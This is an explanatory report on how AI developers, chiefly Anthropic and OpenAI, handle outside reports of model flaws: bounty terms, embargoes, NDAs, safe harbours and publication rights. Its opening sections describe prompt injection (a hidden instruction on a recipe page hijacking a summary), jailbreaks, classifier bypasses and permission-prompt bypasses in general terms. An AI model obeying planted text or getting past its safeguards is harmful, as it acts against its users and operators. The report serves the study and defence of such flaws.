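# Reporting flaws in AI models: what developers' disclosure policies ask for, and whether they allow open publication

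## What is a model flaw, and what does responsible disclosure mean?

A disclosure policy is a company's rules for reports of faults in its products: which faults it wants to hear about, whether it pays for reports, and what the finder may tell the public afterwards. Several AI developers (companies that train and offer AI models, also called labs) have adopted such policies because their own staff cannot foresee everything that goes wrong when outsiders use a model in unplanned ways. The developers took most of their vocabulary from software security, where finders and companies have argued over the same issues since the late 1980s, but that vocabulary only partly fits AI models.

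A model flaw is behaviour of an AI model, or of the safeguards around it, that breaks a safety or security policy, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the channels for reporting AI faults, also includes breaches of unwritten policies. It uses "incident" only for a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a broken policy. A flaw may exist for months before it causes an incident, and many never cause one.

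### Kinds of finding

Some of the flaws that researchers report to AI developers are infrastructure vulnerabilities, which are ordinary security bugs in a developer's websites, accounts, code or servers, not in its models. For example, a visitor to a chatbot's site might change one digit in the web address and see the titles of a stranger's conversations because a programmer forgot to check whether the visitor had permission to see them. Adding that check would fix the bug.

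In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where a model will read it, and the text makes the model act against its user or the operator, the business that runs a service on the model. For example, a web page with a soup recipe might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to finish with a rhyme about ducks. When a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the recipe, the summary ends with the rhyme. The same trick is more serious against an agent, a model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, if the agent can open mail or spend money. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which announces a reward programme, lists cases in which "attacker text is able to reliably hijack a victim's agent" among the findings the company wants.

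A jailbreak is a way for a user, acting as the attacker, to prompt a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a pupil might disguise a request so that a homework helper with a rule against bad language produces a mild swear word. Most jailbreaks are narrow, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. This makes it far more serious, because the attacker doesn't have to find a new method for each request. To defend against this threat, some developers run a safety classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A way around the classifier is also a model flaw, even if the model itself behaves as before.

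In a training-data leak, a model reproduces passages from its training text. Reproducing a page of a Victorian novel word for word harms nobody, but reproducing a private person's home address would breach that person's privacy. A researcher who sees a model reproduce the novel has reason to check whether it also reproduces personal information.

### How software security came to handle a found bug

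Someone who finds a bug in a company's software can keep quiet, publish everything immediately, or tell the vendor (the company that makes the software) and publish later. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, an undated guide for newcomers, describes these options. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and vendors.

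One option CERT/CC lists is "no disclosure", which keeps all information about the bug private. Vendors sometimes prefer this, and sometimes enforce it with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the finder from sharing the information it covers.

Immediate publication is usually called full disclosure. The finder publishes all the details, including a proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack), and gives the vendor less than a day's warning or none. From 1993, finders could do this on Bugtraq, an open mailing list. Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that ran the list, defended the approach in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, arguing mainly that an honest finder is seldom the first to know of a bug. He also pointed out that many people who posted to Bugtraq had told the vendor beforehand, so supporters and opponents of full disclosure differed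 less than their arguments suggested.

Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw first, then publishing after a fix or an agreed time. The embargo is the limited period during which the flaw is kept from the public. Open disclosure means any step that makes a flaw's existence or details public, whether or not someone reported it privately first. Coordinated disclosure therefore normally ends in open disclosure.

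"Responsible disclosure" is the older name for coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC considers the term too vague because "responsible" draws attention to who is good or bad and away from the problem that needs fixing. In one version of its guide, the finder informs the vendor and suggests a timeline, and may publish when that time runs out even if the vendor disagrees or does not reply. In another version, CERT/CC describes a negotiation over the date and adds that full disclosure may follow if the two sides fail to agree. Both versions let the finder publish without the vendor's consent. A company that demands a private report and sets no end to the embargo is asking for something closer to silence, even if it calls this responsible disclosure.

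The practice grew out of an emergency in November 1988, when a self-copying program later known as the Morris worm disabled large parts of the early Internet. According to FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, the people who fought it worked in isolation, duplicated effort and issued conflicting solutions. In a confidential memo to the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Scherlis and Squires recommended a national team on duty around the clock. The Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute followed on 14 November, according to Communications of the ACM. That team, which became CERT/CC, has coordinated disclosures ever since.

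Even with a central mediator, there was no settled limit on how long a vendor could take. In June 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, which a University of Fribourg chronology lists as the first attempt to formalise disclosure to vendors. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, the policy's second version gave vendors five working days to answer the finder and encouraged publication if they did not. Vendors did not have to produce a fix in that time.

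The best-known limit today, 90 days, comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious bugs in widely used products, including those of other companies. In a 2020 trial, the team published its findings on day 90 even if the vendor had fixed the bug earlier. Willis (2021) announced the team's replacement for this, the "90+30" rule. If the vendor issues a fix within the 90 days, Project Zero withholds the technical details for another 30 days so that users have time to install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* shortens the 90 days to seven for bugs that attackers are already using against real people.

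In July 2025 Project Zero added an experiment to its policy. Within about a week of reporting a bug, it would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days expire, but give no technical details (Willis, 2025). The public then knows that a flaw exists, and how long the vendor has had to fix it, months before anyone publishes how it works. None of these time limits is legally binding. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) describes the custom more loosely: most vendors and researchers in traditional computing have settled on giving the vendor "some time".

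Around this custom a few institutions have grown up that AI developers have since copied:

- A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports that meet its rules. OpenAI (2023) opened one in April 2023 through Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programmes for others, with rewards from $200 to $20,000.
- An unpaid disclosure programme offers an address for reports and a set of rules, and usually thanks or public credit, but no money.
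- A CVE is a public identifier for a known software vulnerability. Its inventors wanted every bug to have one standard name, so that people with different tools and different views of it could be sure that they meant the same thing.
- A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action, or not to close accounts, over research done in good faith. Without one, a finder may break a company's terms of use merely by testing its product.

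### Where a model flaw departs from a software bug

Programmers fix an ordinary bug by changing particular lines of code, and anyone can rerun the attack to check that it now fails. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and there is seldom a single number or line of code to correct. The developer can train the model further, reword its standing instructions or put a safety classifier in front of it. Each of these may block the reported prompt but not a close variant, and may also make the model refuse harmless requests. An embargo normally ends when a fix is released, but for a model flaw that date is unclear.

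Project Zero grants its extra 30 days because customers are slow to install updates. Slow installation is a weaker reason for a long embargo when a developer runs a model on its own servers, because the developer can change the model for everybody at once. CERT/CC notes the same advantage for online software services in general.

A flaw may also appear only some of the time, because a language model usually selects each word partly at random. The same prompt may draw a refusal on one attempt and a forbidden answer on the next. If a jailbreak works in 2 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. If the developer cuts the success rate to 0.2 per cent, the probability over 100 attempts falls to about 18 per cent, but over 1,000 attempts it is still about 86 per cent. Whether the developer has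 fixed the flaw therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before the developer notices and closes the account.

Randomness also makes reports hard to check, because an employee who tries the prompt once and gets a refusal may wrongly dismiss the finding. The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted need to know the model, its version, how the finder reached it (website, programming interface or someone else's product) and the finder's location to act on a report. Most of the forms in the study had a standard field only for the model's name, or left the rest to free text.

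A single technique may also work on several companies' models, because developers train them by similar methods on similar text. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws "universal" because they affect many systems, whereas a universal jailbreak is one that works on many kinds of request. The finder has to send each developer a separate report on a different form, because recipients do not pass reports on by default. Some of the researchers who approached Longpre's team had found flaws like this and did not know where to send them. An embargo over several companies is also fragile, since the first to publish its countermeasure may reveal the method while the others are still exposed.

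Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. A flaw in a shared component affects every product that contains it, but the component's maker can write the fix. CERT/CC faced the harder version with classifiers, systems that sort inputs such as images into categories. It had published a warning that an attacker can cause misclassification in any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. The inventors of the method had no product to repair, and CERT/CC could not easily tell which products relied on it. CERT/CC concluded that the traditional approach, which treats the vendor as best placed to fix the problem, may not suit some AI flaws.

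Model flaws can also be harder to prove safely than software bugs. A finder can usually prove a software bug with a harmless demonstration, such as making the target computer open its calculator. But the most direct proof that a jailbreak defeats a rule against weapons advice is a transcript containing that advice. Publishing the transcript may give readers the harmful content as well as the method, while a finder who leaves it out may not be believed. With sexual images of children, the finder can commit an offence by holding or sending the proof, whatever the motive. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms, gave reporters any guidance on such material. The team was building its own form to connect the existing systems, not replace them, so it had some interest in finding gaps, but anyone can check the count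 against the forms.

Finally, some developers release their weights for anyone to download. They can publish an improved version later, but they cannot recall copies already downloaded, and users who prefer the flawed version can keep it indefinitely. The closest parallel in CERT/CC's guide is the cheap connected device that needs new firmware or physical replacement, which may never happen. For a flaw in released weights, an embargo allows time to warn the businesses that run the model and let them add their own safeguards, but the flaw will not be gone when the embargo ends.

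### What developers promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, the fourth of which concerns flaws found by outsiders. In the full text, reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies acknowledge that weaknesses may remain even after thorough red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers). They commit either to "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses" or to including AI systems in their existing bounty programmes. They give "unsafe behaviors" as an example of a weakness, so the commitment covers model flaws as well as server bugs. The public fact sheet, archived as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents,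 refers more briefly to "third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities" and gives the purpose as finding and fixing them quickly.

The July promise applied only to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at that moment, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, so it didn't cover flaws in any model then on the market. Eight more companies joined in September under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which kept the fourth commitment word for word but changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. This extended the promise to smaller developers but still excluded every model they had already built.

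Neither text defines "responsible disclosure", sets a time limit for the embargo, specifies whether the finder may publish, or offers a safe harbour. In the second commitment, the signatories did agree to work toward sharing information about "attempts to circumvent safeguards" with other companies and governments.

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with 16 organisations. Nine of them had already signed the White House text; the others were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The new commitments say less about reporting flaws than the White House text did. In the copy held as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories affirm a list of existing best practices, including "to incentivize third-party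 discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", but the text no longer mentions bounties, contests, prizes or disclosure by the finder. The detailed paragraphs after the list concern risk thresholds and the safety frameworks that each company was to publish. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, when the British government updated the list of signatories on its official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

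The White House set up no mechanism to check whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using only what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. They scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. For the commitment on outside reporting, they gave one point for a bounty, contest or prize and one for including AI systems in an existing bug bounty. The average score was 34.4 per cent, and eight companies scored zero.

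That average is slightly harsh, because the commitment required only one of the two measures. Judging by the figures, three companies earned both points and five earned one, so eight of 16 met the literal wording. The zeros are harder to excuse because, although a company might have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, outsiders can't respond to a reward programme they have never heard of.

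## What do Anthropic's rules let a researcher report and publish?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has several sets of rules for people who find flaws in its products. It runs one programme for bugs in its websites and software, another for jailbreaks that expose information about biological weapons, and a third for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It takes reports of other jailbreaks by email. Depending on which channel they choose, researchers may be allowed to give talks about a flaw a month later or forbidden from ever describing it.

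### Bugs in websites and accounts

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (last updated 14 February 2025) covers the company's internet-facing systems, websites and apps. The security contact file on Anthropic's website, which is valid until 31 December 2026, still links to the policy. The policy's examples are all infrastructure vulnerabilities, such as wrong settings or ways for users to gain permissions they shouldn't have. It excludes phishing, account takeovers, attacks that overload a server, and systems that suppliers run for Anthropic.

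Researchers send their reports through an online form. Anthropic asks them to limit each report to one vulnerability and include any plans for publication, and it promises to acknowledge each report within three business days. The policy offers no reward, and a researcher who demands payment before revealing a bug breaks its terms.

The researcher also agrees to "avoid disclosing the existence of or any details relating to the discovered vulnerability" to anyone else until Anthropic gives her written notice. Anthropic adds in a note directly afterward, "We fully support researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover," and explains that it only wants to coordinate the timing so that early publication doesn't harm its customers or others.

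The ban and the right are compatible only if Anthropic gives its notice within a reasonable time. Anthropic promises to work with the finder toward "timely and safe disclosure", but the policy sets no deadline. If a bug is hard to fix and Anthropic's staff stop answering, the finder has to keep waiting. Under Project Zero's rules, she could publish on day 90. Because the ban covers even the bug's existence, she also could not announce the bug early without details, as Project Zero now does.

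Anthropic leaves researchers free to report similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services, and writes that it "will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". If a bug affects several AI services, Anthropic wants the researcher to send each company a separate report.

On 7 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for others, and directed new reports to a paid bug bounty, also on HackerOne. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a bug that its staff can reproduce, and pays once for several bugs that share a cause. Every report needs a working proof of concept. The only amount given in the rules of 7 May is a discretionary $100 for a report that leads to a new warning in the documentation or for a bug that another company fixes with Anthropic's help. The finder also grants Anthropic full rights to use the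 report, and to share it with third parties, to deal with the bug.

The publication clause hardly changed. Anthropic replaced "written notice" with "written confirmation", which sounds a little more like permission. It also added an instruction to follow HackerOne's disclosure guidelines, but no deadline of its own.

### Jailbreaks sent by email

Both sets of rules exclude most model flaws. The 2025 policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of prompts and responses. The bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

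Anthropic still invites emailed reports of jailbreaks in both its 2025 policy and its bug bounty rules, and asks for enough detail for its staff to repeat the attack. The 2025 policy lists usersafety@, at the company's own domain. The bug bounty rules list modelbugbounty@, which the unpaid programme on HackerOne also used before it closed. Someone reporting a jailbreak in late 2026 has reason to prefer modelbugbounty@ because it appears in the newer text, but Anthropic has not corrected the older one.

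Neither text mentions prompt injection. The bug bounty does cover a related fault, which is bypassing the permission prompt that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the user before it runs a command. A planted instruction that makes Claude Code run a command without permission might therefore count as a software bug. One that only puts a false sentence into a summary looks more like a problem with model content, which is out of scope, but Anthropic decides how to classify it. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a general fix for permission bypasses and warned that it would probably close new reports of them as duplicates.

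Anthropic gives no publication rule for jailbreaks reported by email. On a literal reading, the 2025 policy's ban on early disclosure applies to technical vulnerabilities in the company's information systems. Jailbreaks are outside the policy, so neither the ban nor the "right to publicly disclose" would apply to them. But Anthropic uses "vulnerability" more loosely elsewhere. Its announcement of a bounty for universal jailbreaks defined a universal jailbreak as "a vulnerability that consistently bypasses Claude's safety measures" (Anthropic, 2025). A cautious researcher who found a jailbreak therefore could not be sure that the company would consider her free to publish it.

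The safe harbour raises the same doubt. In both the 2025 policy and the bug bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research and disclosure if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. She must test only to find and report flaws, do no more than is needed to prove them, keep no data and leave other people's accounts alone. She must also obey all applicable laws, not live in a country under US sanctions, and report without threats or conditions. Anthropic judges "in our sole determination" whether she has met these terms, and its promise is subject to its own legal obligations.

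The policy excludes attacks on the model itself, so a researcher who carries one out may not qualify for safe harbour, however careful she is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) give the same warning about developers' safe harbours in general in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and has reported jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

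Anthropic's safe harbour also covers only legal action. It does not include a promise to keep a researcher's account open, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, allows the company to limit, suspend or terminate a user's access if it suspects a violation.

HackerOne had marked the closed unpaid programme as covered by its standard safe harbour, but the same field is empty for the bug bounty. This may be an oversight, since Anthropic's wording is almost identical in the two programmes. HackerOne's field for an AI-specific safe harbour is empty for both.

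### The bounty for biological jailbreaks

In summer 2024 Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. A second round ended on 18 May 2025 and offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against safeguards Anthropic had not yet released. The round covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four days later the company moved the participants to a new programme focused on its Claude Opus 4 model.

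Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, sets out the current terms. The programme has no closing date and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must get past Constitutional Classifiers, which are safety classifiers that Anthropic builds from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and draw out detailed harmful information about biological threats. The page doesn't mention chemical or nuclear weapons, so a jailbreak limited to those would have been in scope for the 2025 round but probably isn't now.

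Researchers apply through a form, and Anthropic invites those it accepts to join on HackerOne. After signing an NDA, they receive a list of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its live classifiers. They may use this copy only for authorised red-teaming. This gives participants explicit permission to attack a model, which they would not have under the 2025 policy. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and pays on a sliding scale. Because the rubric is not public, participants cannot work out beforehand what a partial success would earn.

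Participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's express permission to disclose anything else, including the questions, the names of other participants, details of the classifiers, and any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". The page gives no end date for these restrictions.

Anthropic may use, store, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything further. It could describe a participant's jailbreak in a research paper while the participant is still barred from describing it in a lecture.

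Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak should keep quiet until the developer has had time to fix it. They object to requiring silence after that, which they think protects developers' reputations more than the public. They would let an NDA cover the harmful answers and the full prompts, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers notify governments and other developers.

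The essay infers the companies' motives from the contracts, but part of the secrecy has a more favourable explanation. Close variants of a "resolved" jailbreak may still work after the repair, so its details can still help an attacker. Publishing the test questions would also make them less useful for testing. These reasons justify withholding the method and the questions, but they are much weaker reasons to forbid a researcher from saying that she found a universal jailbreak in March and that Anthropic fixed it in May.

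The terms are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise about other companies' services. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. The help page suggests she may not, because it requires consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme. She might argue that she was reporting a separate flaw in the other company's model. The NDA she signed may also address the question more precisely than the help page.

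Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), another help page dated 16 March 2026, links to a form that anyone can use to report universal jailbreaks on biological threats without first joining the bounty. In May 2025, Anthropic had already begun accepting reports of such jailbreaks that people came across on social media and forums. The essay therefore overstates its case when it claims that people outside the bounties have nowhere to disclose these jailbreaks safely to developers.

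So there is a way to report biological jailbreaks, though the paper's concern about safety has some merit. The page contains no safe harbour for people who use the form, and nothing about payment, an NDA or publication.

### The programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic's most open terms apply to cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with attacks on computer systems. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model after a reported jailbreak of this kind, and lifted them in July 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would open a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

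Anthropic announced the opening in a post on Fable 5's safeguards, which also indicates what the company would consider a jailbreak worth reporting. The model's classifiers should block requests for ransomware, the sabotage of power or water systems, and other uses that benefit attackers far more than defenders. They should also block legitimate security work that criminals also do, such as writing a program that exploits a bug. Anthropic is much less worried about searches for bugs that other widely available models can already find, although it blocks a large share of them as a safety margin. Tricks that make Claude reveal its standing instructions don't count as jailbreaks worth reporting, because Anthropic publishes those instructions.

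The announcement contains no terms on pay or publication, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them on 3 August 2026. They say the programme is unpaid and anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they are explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

These terms closely resemble the publication clause in the 2025 policy, where Anthropic also describes its request as about timing. That clause requires written notice and has no deadline. If Anthropic reused it for the cyber programme, a researcher who could not agree a date with Anthropic would have no guaranteed way to publish. The programme would still be far more open than the biological bounty, because Anthropic would treat publication as the normal outcome.

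On 22 November 2026 the announcement still named only Fable 5. Anthropic may accept cyber jailbreaks in later models through the same programme, but it does not promise this in the announcement. A researcher who wants to be sure that the open terms apply to a later model would have to ask first. The general mailbox, modelbugbounty@, takes reports about any model but has no publication terms.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast between the two programmes to outside pressure. They argue that Anthropic had a strong incentive to show it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks after the government suspended access to Fable 5, and that it had faced no similar shock over biology. The timing supports their argument. The subject matter may also have played a part, because security researchers expect to publish what they find, and a company that imposed an NDA on them might receive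 few reports. Nothing Anthropic has published shows which factor mattered more.

### One researcher with three findings

Suppose that on Tuesday 1 December 2026 a researcher has three unreported findings. The first is a bug in Anthropic's account system that lets an ordinary team member give herself administrator rights. The second is a universal jailbreak that draws out information on biological threats, and the third is a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5.

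She demonstrates the account bug on two accounts of her own and reports it through the HackerOne bug bounty. Anthropic should acknowledge the report by Friday 4 December. She may not tell the public or any third party even that the bug exists until the company confirms in writing, whether that takes two weeks or a year. She may then publish the technical details on the agreed date. If another AI company's service has a similar bug, she may report it to that company at once.

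The researcher has to choose a channel before she reports the biological jailbreak, because the channel determines what she can say later. If she joins the bounty, she can earn up to $35,000 and may announce that she is a participant, but she may publish the jailbreak only with Anthropic's express permission, even after the fix. As the help page is worded, she would need the same permission to tell a government or another developer.

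If she uses the open form or the mailbox instead, Anthropic's published terms don't require her to sign an NDA or wait for its consent to publish. But they also don't promise her payment, a reply or a clear safe harbour. She might report by email, wait for a fix, and then publish a short account without the prompts or the model's answers. Publishing would probably rule out a later bounty, since Anthropic pays only for new jailbreaks.

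The researcher reports the cyber jailbreak to the separate HackerOne programme and receives no payment. She may publish it after coordinating the date with Anthropic, and she may report it to other affected developers without waiting. If she had found it in a newer Claude model, she could not assume that these terms applied.

Her position is harder if both jailbreaks use the same technique, which is quite possible with a universal jailbreak. Under the cyber programme, she could publish the technique after agreeing a date. But if she had signed an NDA for the biological bounty, she would still need Anthropic's express consent, so by accepting that bounty she might lose the right to describe how the technique works in the cyber jailbreak.

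### Deadlines for other companies and disclosure between developers

Unless she uses a channel with no publication terms, the researcher has no date after which she may publish without Anthropic's agreement. When Anthropic finds bugs in other companies' software, it does set a deadline after which it may publish without the maintainers' agreement. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened that deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity bugs and to 45 for all others, starting with reports Anthropic makes from 1 January 2027. If the maintainers don't answer, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days.

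Anthropic shortened its deadlines because it believes AI models now find bugs so well that someone else is likely to find the same bug soon, and because the models also help people write fixes faster. A 90-day embargo made sense when a bug could be expected to stay private for months, which Anthropic no longer expects. Google's Project Zero will also shorten its 90-day deadline, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). The magazine also notes that Anthropic's new deadlines do not generally apply to bugs that outside researchers report to Anthropic.

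The company is somewhat flexible about its deadlines. It will negotiate a longer period for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure. In November it also acknowledged that some serious bugs had passed the old 90-day limit unpublished, and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

Anthropic could reasonably argue that a fixed deadline suits ordinary bugs better than jailbreaks, because it is hard to establish when a model flaw has been fixed. That reason doesn't apply to the account bug in the example, which is the same kind of fault that Anthropic reports to others and is on servers that Anthropic controls. If 30 days is generally enough for an outside vendor, Anthropic has no obvious reason to keep its own period open-ended.

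In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, a 2023 statement to the British government, Anthropic called for AI developers to have "a process by which we can disclose to each other any significant risks", along with the measures against them. It was testing such a process with other AI labs and committed to sharing what it learned with them and with governments. The statement cited coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity, but its proposal gave independent researchers no role and did not mention publication.

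Anthropic's later rules leave much of the work of informing other developers to the researcher who finds a flaw. The 2025 policy makes her responsible for sending a separate report to each affected company, and the cyber programme allows her to do so. In the biological bounty, where a weakness shared across developers' models could matter most, she apparently needs permission to tell other companies, while Anthropic may pass her submission to anyone.

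The exchange that Anthropic proposed in 2023 can therefore still happen, but the finder cannot know whether it has. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

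## What do OpenAI's rules let a researcher report and publish?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, pays for a wider range of findings than Anthropic does. It runs one bounty for security bugs, another for ways to abuse its products, and a private one for jailbreaks that expose biological information. But it has no open programme for jailbreaks like the one Anthropic started for Claude Fable 5. Its rules on when researchers may publish are spread across several texts that aren't quite consistent.

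### The 2023 bug bounty

According to The Verge's *OpenAI offers bug bounty for ChatGPT*, OpenAI offered no reward for jailbreaks when it opened its bounty in April 2023. The November 2025 rules for the programme, now called the Security Bug Bounty, still excluded them, along with hallucinations and answers that contain malicious code. OpenAI explains there that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It makes an exception for problems with a model's answers that also have a security impact its staff can verify directly, such as an answer that exposes another customer's data.

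The explanation is partly right, because when a programme pays per bug, it is hard to decide whether ten variants of a prompt count as one finding or ten. But OpenAI's later practice weakens it. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post on preparations for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure the company's safeguards still stop them. OpenAI can evidently identify a single jailbreak, block it and test the fix, even if a close variant still works.

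People can report model flaws through a separate feedback form, but OpenAI doesn't pay for those reports. It may reward academic research on model safety "in some very limited cases", and it invites authors to email their papers to disclosure@openai.com. Researchers write papers to publish them, so this is one of the few places where OpenAI seems to expect publication. OpenAI doesn't say whether authors should wait for a fix before publishing.

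OpenAI raised its maximum reward for ordinary security bugs from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (OpenAI, *Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). By March 2026 it had paid for 409 vulnerabilities (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*). In November 2026 it added bonuses that can bring the total for an exceptional finding to $172,000 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

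One of the new bonuses is a five-tier reward for loyalty, which gives a regular participant more to lose if she has a dispute with OpenAI over a publication date. The earlier payments could be modest. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that the firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a bug that let it read private chats.

### How long a finder has to wait

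A finder who uses the Security Bug Bounty must keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release. In the November 2025 rules, OpenAI says the team aims to do this within 90 days of receiving the report. Unlike Project Zero's 90-day deadline, this is only a target. If OpenAI misses it, the finder must still keep the details confidential and has no remedy under the rules.

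She is still slightly better off than someone who reports a bug to Anthropic, which names no period at all. OpenAI's rule also covers only the details of a bug, so she could arguably announce that one exists, which Anthropic forbids. But the programme also adopts Bugcrowd's standard disclosure terms, which she would need to check before announcing anything.

In its short *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, last updated on 20 November 2025, OpenAI welcomes good-faith research, links to the bounty, and asks people to report security incidents in encrypted form. The policy contains neither the duty of confidentiality nor the 90 days. OpenAI writes that information sent this way "must be shared unconditionally", but doesn't explain the phrase. The natural reading is that the sender may not first demand a payment or a publication date. OpenAI says on a help page that the policy explains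 how to request authorisation for testing and which tests are in scope, but the policy covers neither.

The company's CVE assignment policy, also dated 20 November 2025, contains a third version of the rule. OpenAI (2025) asks reporters not to share or publicise the details while it works on a fix. Once it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, it will work with the reporter on a timeline for disclosure. It aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and, if asked, credits the reporter by name or alias. It also promises to keep the report confidential, except from "relevant partners".

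Under the CVE policy, the embargo depends on when the flaw is repaired, while under the bounty rules it depends on the security team's permission. The bounty rules override conflicting agreements, so a participant should assume that their stricter duty applies to her. Someone who doesn't want the money could email disclosure@, an address in OpenAI's security contact file, and might then be free to publish sooner. But she might also give up the bounty rules' safe harbour.

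### The safe harbour

OpenAI authorises any testing that complies with its rules and promises safe harbour for it. The rules also take precedence over other agreements, which should help researchers whose tests would otherwise break the terms of use. In return, researchers must promptly report what they find, test only systems that are in scope, and interact only with their own accounts. If a bug exposes other people's data or OpenAI's confidential data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies of the data. OpenAI denies safe harbour to anyone who uses threats or extortion to get a response.

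Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI expressly extends this protection to research on model issues, if the researcher follows the policy. That condition is awkward for someone who has found a jailbreak, because OpenAI wrote the policy for software bugs. Researchers must use the Bugcrowd programme for all communication about vulnerabilities, but they can't report model issues there. They also need the security team's authorisation to publish, but jailbreak reports go through the feedback form, and OpenAI doesn't explain who would authorise publication.

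A researcher could argue that the confidentiality rule covers only vulnerabilities and that a jailbreak isn't one, because OpenAI distinguishes model issues from discrete bugs. But OpenAI calls jailbreaks "AI model safety vulnerabilities" in its CVE policy. If she relies on the safe harbour, she would be wise to get OpenAI's written agreement before publishing.

### No public identifier for model flaws

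OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority, so it can issue CVEs for bugs in its own products. Its assignment policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content policies, and the company directs people who find them to "dedicated channels" that it doesn't name. Even a serious jailbreak of ChatGPT therefore gets no public identifier from OpenAI and no entry on its list of confirmed CVEs.

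OpenAI rarely issues CVEs for bugs on its own servers either. It generally keeps them for important, exploitable bugs in software it distributes, such as an app on a customer's computer. There is a practical case for this, because a CVE helps customers work out which update they need, and customers can't update OpenAI's servers.

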